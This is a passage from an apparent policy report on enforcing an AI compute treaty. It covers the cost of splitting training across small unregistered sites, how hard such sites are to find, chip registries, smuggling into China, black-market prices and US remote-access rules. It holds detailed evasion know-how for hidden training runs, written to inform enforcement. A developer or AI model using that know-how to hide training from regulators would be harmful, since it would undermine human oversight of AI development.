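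Software accounts for more than four-fifths of that second sum. The treaty would restrict AI research as well as training, and the two-year limit depends mainly on how well those restrictions work. With hardware and spending slowing as assumed, the limit would be ten months if software kept improving threefold a year and more than eleven years if software stopped improving.

The limit on run length in today's open race is also less firm than it looks. Epoch AI's main estimate is now 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. It leaves out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the original formula with 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not seem to choose run lengths as the formula assumes.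 On average, they trained on chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, and several said they gave little thought to waiting for better ones.

An evader also loses little compute by training for less than the optimal time. In the formula, a run half the optimal length that starts later and ends at the same deadline still gets 82% of the maximum compute. This matters if the chance of being caught grows with every month of operation. The 82% figure assumes that the evader can buy better hardware when it comes out, which would be difficult under a treaty that tracks new chips.

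With the same hardware, a shorter run performs less computation. Rahman writes that the simulated operations would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months. That is true of the larger ones if the threshold is the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP. But six months is a quarter of the two years, so the 34-site run would reach only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of local-equivalent compute, and the two-site run would fall well short of 10²⁴. To complete the same training in six months, the evader would need four times as many chips, plus more to make up for the extra copies lowering η.

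### A limit on memory as well as speed

The draft treaty originally defined a reportable cluster by its computing speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a model of up to 240 billion parameters. Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. A site that exceeded either limit would have to register.

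The memory limit reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered site to about 91 billion parameters. The evader must either overtrain a small model or split a larger one across sites and accept the resulting delays. Rahman estimates that reaching the same model quality would take about five times as many sites, and that a 10²⁵-FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. Each site would be smaller and cost about 30% as much as before, so most of the burden would be finding, staffing and hiding the extra sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published a month before the study, estimated that the cost would nearly double and said that the treaty's definition now included the limit.

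The limit seems to place little burden on honest owners. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit, and machines for rendering graphics generally use another kind of memory that would not count toward it.

The memory limit would not change two of the three headline prices, however, because the cheapest simulated arrangements at 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already fit within it. It would raise costs in the middle of the range, where evaders gain most from training large models on few sites, but would not affect the $1.6 million run that breaks the treaty's ban.

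### What the prices leave out

Rahman calculates each price by multiplying the ordinary market price of a chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover networking, which roughly doubles it. The networking figure comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which counted only the value that hardware loses during a run and the energy it uses. Rahman counts the full purchase price and no energy. That seems reasonable for an evader who keeps the chips busy for two years and may be unable to resell them openly.

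The market price is more doubtful. Scher and colleagues valued sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, a quarter more than Rahman assumes for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which tends to raise prices even for lawful buyers. An evader buying through unofficial channels pays a further premium. The total rises in proportion to the chip price, so a 50% higher price would raise it from $31 million to about $46 million.

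The simulated costs leave out buildings, power, staff and repairs, which grow with the number of sites. Rahman takes a failure rate of one per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's Llama 3.1 run. At that rate, the two-site run would have a failure about every two months, the 34-site run would have one every four days, and the 4,706-site run, with about 75,000 chips, would have 36 a day. Idle chips may fail less often, but the largest run would still need a large repair operation, with crews travelling to sites every day for two years.

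At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest run would need 75,000, or about half a percent. To rule out such a run just by counting chips, a registry would have to account for about 99.5% of the world's stock. No realistic registry could rule out the 34-site run this way, because it would need only 544 chips.

Text is a harder constraint. The simulator assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh training data, which Rahman acknowledges is generous, because the largest runs would need "tens of trillions" of unique tokens, more than anyone has gathered from the open web. Dividing each published run's raw operations by six times its number of parameters gives about 3 trillion tokens at the lowest level, 28 trillion at the middle one and 235 trillion at the top. A single cluster reaching 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of the right size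 would need only about 20 trillion. An evader with that many tokens would have to go through them nearly twelve times to complete the top-level run, and Rahman's expectation that repetition would reduce quality only "moderately" seems optimistic for that many passes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* speculates that text written by other models could substantially raise the ceiling on training runs, but producing 200 trillion tokens would itself take a great deal of computing.

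### From sixteen copies to thousands

Rahman's efficiency factors rest on experiments with at most 16 copies, and the simulated runs use up to 250 times as many. Two later studies tested many more copies than those experiments, though only of small models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained up to 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model. Compared with ordinary training, the loss was 16.5% higher with the standard method and 9.7% higher with a new merging method that stops a few strong directions from dominating the combined update.

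Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, got a larger improvement by changing the optimizer that each copy uses while it trains alone. With 96 copies of a 512-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 12% with the standard optimizer and by 2.1% with the least affected one. Each increase is relative to the same optimizer's result in ordinary training. The best 96-copy model was 3.9% worse than the best ordinary result from any optimizer.

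The relation between loss and compute in Google's experiments allows a rough conversion of these penalties into η. A 12% higher loss is equivalent to wasting about nine-tenths of the compute (η = 0.1), and a 3.9% higher loss to an η of about 0.45. Rahman's value for 101 sites, 0.26, falls between the two. The simulated model is about 300 times larger than the tested one, and both studies found that the penalty shrinks as models grow, so a competent evader using the newer methods would probably achieve an η above 0.26.

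Better optimizers could greatly reduce the price of the top run. The evader turns to the very expensive arrangement, with its idle chips, only because η is so low at several hundred copies. If η at 625 sites were 0.4 instead of 0.15, the $441 million run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP of local-equivalent compute at about a ninth of the published price. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation from Google's data, in which every eightfold increase in sites raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, gives an η of about 0.28 at 625 sites. Even with a higher η, the model would be far too small for its budget, so its quality would improve much less than its compute.

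Other evidence suggests that the top run would be even less efficient than the simulation assumes. In the simulation, its η recovers because the copies merge more often, but Belilovsky and colleagues found that frequent merging hardly helped. With 64 copies of their smaller model and the standard optimizer, the loss was 11% above ordinary training when the copies merged every 30 steps and 9.6% above it when they merged after every step. Most of the increase came from each copy working with a smaller, noisier batch of data, regardless of how often the copies merged. The comparison is loose because the setup differed from Rahman's in other ways, including a simpler method of merging.

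Splitting a model across sites adds more uncertainty. If each copy were split into eight groups of layers and compression did as much harm as in Rahman's cautious estimate, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites would be 49% below the central figure. The $3.8 billion estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low. The $1.6 million estimate is much more reliable because it involves only two copies of the model, and Google has directly measured the loss from using two copies.

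## How detectability changes with the size of a computing site

An evader accepts the inefficiency of small, scattered sites because they are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU*, the fullest survey of how much harder, that outsiders can still find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that detection gets much harder below that size. If a developer deliberately hides a site, outsiders can't rule out that it exists, even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

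Several proposed rules set limits far below that. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in eight proposals for international agreements, roughly converted here to H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would ban clusters above about 10,000 and license those above about 100. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues requires registration at 16. An inspector looking for suspicious buildings has some chance of enforcing the two bans but very little chance of enforcing the lower limits.

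### What a building gives away

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd from above. Smaller computing sites use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, so they stand out less.

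| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | High, and hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Fairly high, unless someone hides the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Close to none |

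Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data center draws roughly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. At 0.1 megawatts, a hidden site would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

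The methods also need different degrees of cooperation. Anyone can buy satellite images, but aircraft need access to the airspace and electricity records must come from a utility. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise must be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. A government hiding its own site can refuse to allow any of these methods except satellite imaging. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as "one complementary layer" for checking future agreements, and acknowledges that they are sometimes inconclusive.

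### Four missed sites

The 10-megawatt figure rests largely on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

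Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might work well at 5 megawatts or fail completely. The size at which cooling towers become economical suggests that the true limit is somewhere in that gap, but this is an engineering argument, not a measurement. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows only that detection is possible at 10 megawatts. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public literature describes.

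A program that wrongly flagged 1% of a million candidate buildings would leave investigators with 10,000 innocent sites to visit. There is even less evidence about concealed sites. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents is a judgement with large uncertainty.

Even a correct limit would not keep a rule effective for long. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes a 10,000-chip site today would need only a 1,000-chip site in a little over two years. Satellites can usually pick out the larger site but usually miss the smaller one, so the developer would become harder to detect without any new effort at concealment.

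### Counting chips instead of buildings

An authority that can't find every building can try to account for every chip instead. Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt. It estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, of which it could assign 15.7 million to particular companies. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the units measure computing power, and one new chip can count as two or more.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch AI did not list separately, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

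Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to account for most of the world's chips could start with these five companies.

However, knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers divide chip makers' reported revenue among customers, using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending, and put the rest under "Other". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover locations and warns that a chip maker may record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler rather than the final user.

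Epoch AI keeps a separate catalogue of large data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that the sites in it held 15% of the world's total. The share is low mostly because the compilers look only for large sites that they can verify from public sources. The catalogue now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

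Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the world's stock and nearly as much as the 1.1 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data center in the catalogue.

The unexplained part may include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 that indictments and press investigations point to, and scales this up using a guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, which gives a median of 530,000. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their orders, and gives a similar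 median of 700,000.

Most of these chips are probably in Epoch AI's "Other" category, because the chip makers sold them to buyers outside China and the count of Chinese-owned chips excludes smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much higher Chinese total, 2.8 million, because it includes smuggled chips and the cloud capacity that Chinese firms use remotely. Much of the difference is a matter of definition, since rented chips in a foreign data center aren't missing. But ChinaTalk's 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If a treaty began today, the uncertainty about China alone would be larger than the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think is unaccounted for.

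### What two governments might locate together

Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand records. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect.

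*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports the forecasters' estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would first look for large data centers, which hold most of the chips and are hard to hide because they use as much power as a small city. They would then trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

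The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. The forecasters are 80% confident that it would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The missing 1.5% in Alexander's account is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range.

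Even the pessimistic end of the range looks optimistic beside the smuggling figures, since 3% of the world's stock had already reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Both estimates can be right, because smugglers hid those chips from American officials but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them when it joined a deal. The world's stock is also growing quickly. In the scenario it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and the smuggled 660,000 would be only a third of a percent of that. But the estimate still depends on good records, capable enforcement and a Chinese government that didn't start preparing much more than a year before the deal.

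### The missing chips as a clue

Splitting a training run among many small sites makes the sites harder to detect, but it increases the number of chips missing from the register. At the computing speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of today's leading ones, would take about 120,000 H100s a hundred days. At a single site, the chips would draw about 120 megawatts and be very hard to hide. Split among twelve sites, they would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. If they were split among 1,200 sites, hardly any of the sites would be visible from outside. At least 120,000 chips would be missing from the register in every case, and the number would be higher with many sites because the developer would need more chips to make up for the efficiency lost by splitting the run. Buying the chips and staffing the sites would also create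 witnesses and records.

Whether anyone would notice the gap depends on how accurate the register is. The 120,000 chips are about 0.6% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for would be enough for eight such runs at once, so whether such a run is under way can't be determined from today's public count.

The accuracy hoped for in Plan A would not rule out such a run either. If 1.5% of today's stock were missing, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would be hidden. Over the two years that Rahman allows, these chips could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times as much as a leading run today, before any loss from scattering. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period would need only about 16,000 chips, less than 0.1% of the world's stock.

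A good count of chips would limit how well a hidden project could keep up with everyone else. If 98.5% of chips were declared, the rest of the world would have about 66 times as much compute as all the hidden projects combined. That would be a large advantage if the rules let developers use the declared chips to train better models, but a much smaller one if they didn't.

Tracking new chips would make enforcement easier over time. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two remain feasible even under strict limits, because inspectors can follow each chip individually and only a handful of companies make the essential parts. If tracking worked, the authorities would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because only the declared stock could grow afterwards.

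Small runs are still hard to detect. Rahman's 34-site run is too small to show up in a chip count, and each site draws only about as much power as a few homes with electric heating, which is too little for satellites to detect. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, an authority has to rely on tracing individual purchases and on people who know about the project.

### How much a hidden stock could achieve

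The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, its forecasters calculate that a country with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and give their owner a decisive advantage. Plan A's timetable depends on this estimate, because the plan aims to finish the safety work before a cheater could reach that point.

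One reader of AI Futures Project's scenario was baffled that the hidden Chinese project takes until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. In the version without a deal, the leading developers are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause would begin, and the plan requires companies to publish their research, which the hidden project could read. A reply in the discussion attributed the slow progress to limited computing power. The scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open world has some 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research, so the hidden researchers would have about a two-hundredth as much compute for their experiments.

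That answer holds only if progress continues to depend on large amounts of compute. Another critic expected researchers to discover, and probably publish, a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others in the discussion thought this unlikely, and one estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The plan tries to reduce the danger by slowing work on algorithms and letting progress come mainly from more chips, which a hidden project can't download. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this only delays the problem, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and two countries that distrust each other could no longer rely on a deal.

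The same hidden stock matters more under some agreements than others. One participant proposed destroying the chip factories, so that if the agreement broke down, reversing its effects would take a decade or more. A defender of Plan A replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else has capable AI, but might gain a great deal in a world that had given up advanced computing. In that world, the defender argued, the project could by 2040 have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The strictest bans would therefore need the most accurate count of chips.

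The advocate of destroying the factories was less worried, and put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70%. He also doubted that its hardware would survive, because heavily used chips mostly break after about five years. The failure rate that Rahman takes from Meta, equivalent to one failure per chip every 5.7 years, gives this some support, although many of those faults are repairable. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a steady rate, a project that could not replace them would have about 14% left after ten years. A forecast that a hidden stock needs more than a decade to become dangerous should therefore account for how many of its chips would still work by then.

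## Black-market and offshore prices for AI chips and cloud capacity

A developer who wants unregistered chips has to buy or rent them from someone willing to break a rule. The best evidence on what such sellers charge comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, but smugglers still bring them in. In early December 2026, the asking price in China for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips was about $3 million, probably four to five and a half times what a lawful buyer elsewhere would pay. Two years earlier, at least one restricted chip was cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

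Washington bars Nvidia from selling China its two most advanced chip families, Blackwell (which includes the B300) and Rubin. But in 2026 it began to allow sales of the older H200 in return for a 25% share of the proceeds, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The conditions have complicated approvals, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described the shipments that had resumed by September as small and tightly controlled.

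### A fivefold rise in a year

AI chips can be cheaper to rent in a country where their sale is banned. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, while the same server cost about $10 an hour in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites the Financial Times for these figures.

The newest chips, by contrast, have become much more expensive on the black market. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites several Chinese dealers who told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the black-market price of a B300 server had more than doubled from 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) six months earlier. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, both reported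 a price of $2.8 million by early November. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cites the South China Morning Post for a price of $3 million.

Rental rates are the best-documented ordinary prices. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, publishes an index of the hourly rates data centers charge for a B300. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives three readings from the index. The last column below shows the Chinese asking price divided by the cost of renting eight chips around the clock for a year.

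| Date | Asking price in China, B300 server | Ordinary rent per chip-hour | Years of rent for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | $570,000 | $4.55 (November 2025) | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than $1.1 million | No figure | – |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $7.72 (end of October) | 5.2 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $7.19 (24 November) | 6.0 |

These are asking prices, and dealers gain when buyers expect prices to rise. 方 notes that resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300s, so few servers may have sold at $3 million. The November figure is also somewhat uncertain because Downing's headline gives it as the price of a "rack", which can mean a cabinet with 72 chips. The lawful price of such a cabinet would be close to $2.8 million. But the South China Morning Post quoted a similar price for a single server a month later, so the November figure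 is much more likely to be for a single server too.

Lawful purchase prices are harder to establish. The closest comparison is an Indonesian telecoms company's purchase of 2,304 chips of a related Blackwell model for about $100 million, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a second-hand account of a Wall Street Journal report. That is about $43,000 a chip, or $350,000 for eight. The smuggled server of late 2025 cost about 65% more. If lawful prices have since risen as fast as rents, eight chips would now cost about $550,000, and the Chinese price is five and a half times that. Both the premium and the multiple are probably somewhat too high, since the B300 is newer than the model the Indonesian company bought and should cost more. If it costs a third more, the current multiple is about four.

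### Scarcity, risk and exclusion

Part of the rise comes from a general shortage. Demand for AI computing outran supply, and rents rose 58% in a year even for customers not subject to export rules. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in Taiwan's China Times that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. If the shortage had raised prices in China by the same 58%, the $570,000 server would now cost about $900,000. The remaining factor of 3.3 must come from something specific to the Chinese market.

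That remainder has two parts. One compensates sellers for the risk of losing a shipment or going to prison. The other arises because buyers who have no lawful alternative bid against one another for the few chips that get through, and whoever holds chips keeps the extra money. If sellers could bring in as many servers as they liked, competition between them would eliminate the second part, and the price would settle at the lawful cost plus compensation for risk.

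The second part seems to have been large in late 2026. In the same weeks that resellers in China had no B300s, sellers elsewhere were offering thousands of them. A dealer who bought a server for $700,000 and sold it for $3 million would make more than $2 million before expenses. That margin should attract newcomers unless very few servers can get in or the risk has become extreme, and prices alone can't show which. Enforcement clearly plays some part. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the earlier price rise in June to a smuggling crackdown and a freeze at customs.

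Sellers in any black market for chips would charge extra for risk. The further premium that excluded buyers pay depends on how many of them there are and how rich they are. Few other rules would shut out as many wealthy companies as the US controls do, so these prices may not apply elsewhere.

### Used chips lose their discount

Older, slower chips have also become expensive in China, so an evader can't count on them to avoid the premium. The A100 has been on the market for years and has about a third of an H100's speed. Yet James reports that by June 2026, five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also repurposing gaming cards.

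Assuming the usual eight chips, an A100 server is about as fast as two and a half H100s, so $82,000 works out at roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues valued H100s bought in the ordinary way at about $31,000 each in 2025, so a Chinese buyer at the top of the market was paying about the same per unit of speed for worn chips. Before the price tripled, the same computing power would have cost about $11,000, roughly a third of that estimate.

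Old chips remained cheaper than smuggled new ones. A B300 server is about as fast as eighteen H100s, so even at June's price of more than $1.1 million it cost over $60,000 per H100-equivalent, about twice as much as the A100s. Higher running costs offset some of that saving. A100s use about 1.8 times as much electricity as H100s for the same work, and a project would need three times as many of them, with more failures to repair. Under Rahman's proposed memory limit, an unregistered project using A100s would also need about three times as many sites, because sixteen of the larger-memory version would reach the limit with only a third of the computing power of sixteen H100s.

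The A100's price also shows that controls on new chips can make old ones more expensive. When B300s ran out, buyers turned to H200s, H100s and A100s, according to 方. Each step down brought richer customers into a market that had been cheap because they ignored it. A regulator's estimate of the cost of evasion will probably be too low if it is based on today's second-hand prices, because those prices would rise once evaders and others shut out of the new-chip market started buying.

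### Renting abroad until November 2026

For several years Chinese companies could lawfully rent computing power from foreign-owned data centers outside China instead of buying smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains that this was allowed if a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. China Money Network quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, as saying that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". The Indonesian company made its $100 million purchase for this kind of rental, with a Chinese start-up already lined up as the customer. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese firms came to dominate the Southeast Asian rental market.

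In late 2025, renting a server for two years cost about the same as buying a smuggled one. Renting eight B300s at $4.55 an hour each would have cost about $640,000, compared with $570,000 for a smuggled server that still needed a building, power and staff. By December 2026, two years' rent was about $1 million and the smuggled server cost three times as much. Anyone who could rent near the index price had little financial reason to buy a smuggled server, unless they planned to resell it.

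The black-market price reached $2.8 million while renting abroad was still legal, although that alternative should have held it down. Access to rented capacity was already tightening by then. Udinmwen reports that in early November, Nvidia told its cloud customers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. A Chinese firm that could legally rent would not necessarily find a provider with capacity to rent to it.

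The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then restricted the practice itself. Its announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

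- Anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a US license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.
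- Linked data centers count as one. The definition covers facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

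Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. A site with 760 H100s would be hard to spot from outside, but the rule relies on what suppliers know about their customers. The threshold is less strict as a limit on training, because 760 H100s could perform more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume, about twice the EU's training-compute threshold.

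Counting linked sites together is meant to address compute structuring, and cloud rules in other countries may well copy it. The wording seems to describe networks that a data center company builds for itself. Low-communication training instead connects sites through the customer's software over ordinary internet lines, and it is unclear whether that would make two companies' facilities "linked". The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

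### What sellers did next

Some sellers went further than the rule required. They told smaller cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, CNBC found (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A supplier can't easily check what a customer later does with its servers, and the rule also covers later changes of use, so refusing the customer is safer than trusting it to stay under a threshold. Nvidia itself told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

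Sellers then began offering hardware meant for Chinese customers to other buyers. On 25 November, CNBC reported an unusual number of Nvidia chips for sale, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of CNBC's three sources, including Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule. Bloomberg reported the same day that data centers in Asia were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers. Its source, Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, declined to name the sellers or the buyers. Duhamel and Jain both run businesses that benefit from an active resale market, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the fall in rents.

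It is less clear how much of that fall the rule caused. The index dropped 7% between the end of October and 24 November, but The Business Times quotes Jain as saying that prices were already falling in October, before the rule existed. The rise in Chinese rents is easier to connect to the rule. According to 方, B300 rents in China have risen nearly 10% since mid-November, as customers who couldn't buy servers rented instead. The gap between Chinese and American rents therefore widened by almost a fifth over a few weeks.

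The rule had little visible effect on the price of smuggled servers. The price was already $2.8 million before the government announced it, and the difference between that and $3 million is small enough to come from asking different dealers. Buyers may have expected the rule, or older restrictions may already have pushed the price close to the most anyone would pay. It is also too early to see the full effect, because operators have until February to get licenses and Chinese customers will feel it only when existing services end.

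### What would change under a chip registry

A firm hiding a training run from regulators in California or the EU would pay the ordinary price for chips, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act restricts who may buy them. Black-market prices become relevant when a rule controls the hardware itself, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

Export controls leave most of the world free to buy AI chips. A smuggler needs only one dishonest customer among thousands of lawful ones, and that customer may never have to account for the chips again. Under a registry that binds everyone, an owner whose declared chips go missing has to explain the loss at the next inspection. Sellers would want much more money for taking that risk, which would raise the premium. If nobody checked the registry, though, chips would be as easy to get as they were in 2025, when the premium was probably no more than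 65%.

Legal risk to the buyer lowers the market price. A Chinese company that buys smuggled servers breaks American rules, but China does not enforce them. The company can put the servers in an ordinary data center and sell them later, at a profit if prices keep rising. Under a domestic ban, a company that made the same purchase could lose its hardware and its managers could go to prison, so it would offer less for each chip. The market price could then fall even as the full cost of evasion, including the expected penalty, rose. An authority that saw the black-market price fall might therefore conclude that enforcement was failing when it was working.

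Much of China's demand comes from large companies running ordinary products, and a treaty that let them keep registered chips would also remove most of them from the black market. That would shrink the part of the premium caused by competition among excluded buyers. A single project looking for thousands of chips could still drive up the price, and the price quoted for one server is a poor guide to the cost of a thousand.

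Chinese buyers also have substitutes. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese-made chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites, and the availability of those chips limits what the companies will pay for Nvidia's. A registry that covered every manufacturer would remove this limit and raise the premium. If the registry covered only American designs, the limit would remain, and a government with its own chip industry could avoid the black market altogether.

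A treaty that stopped large training runs would also change the lawful price of chips, because it would leave chip owners with spare capacity, as happened to Asian data centers that lost their Chinese customers. Strong demand for running existing models would absorb some of that capacity. But if lawful prices halved and smuggled chips stayed at $3 million a server, the ratio of smuggled to lawful prices would double even though an evader paid the same amount. Dollars per H100-equivalent are therefore a better measure of an evader's costs than the percentage premium.

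Late buyers would be at a disadvantage if an agreement tracked every new chip. Smugglers can now draw on each year's new production, but under such an agreement buyers would compete for a hidden stock that could only shrink. Developers who already owned enough chips when the registry opened, and failed to declare them, would be least affected. They would have paid the ordinary price and would forgo only the premium they could have earned by selling the chips.

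## How concealed purchases and operations have been exposed

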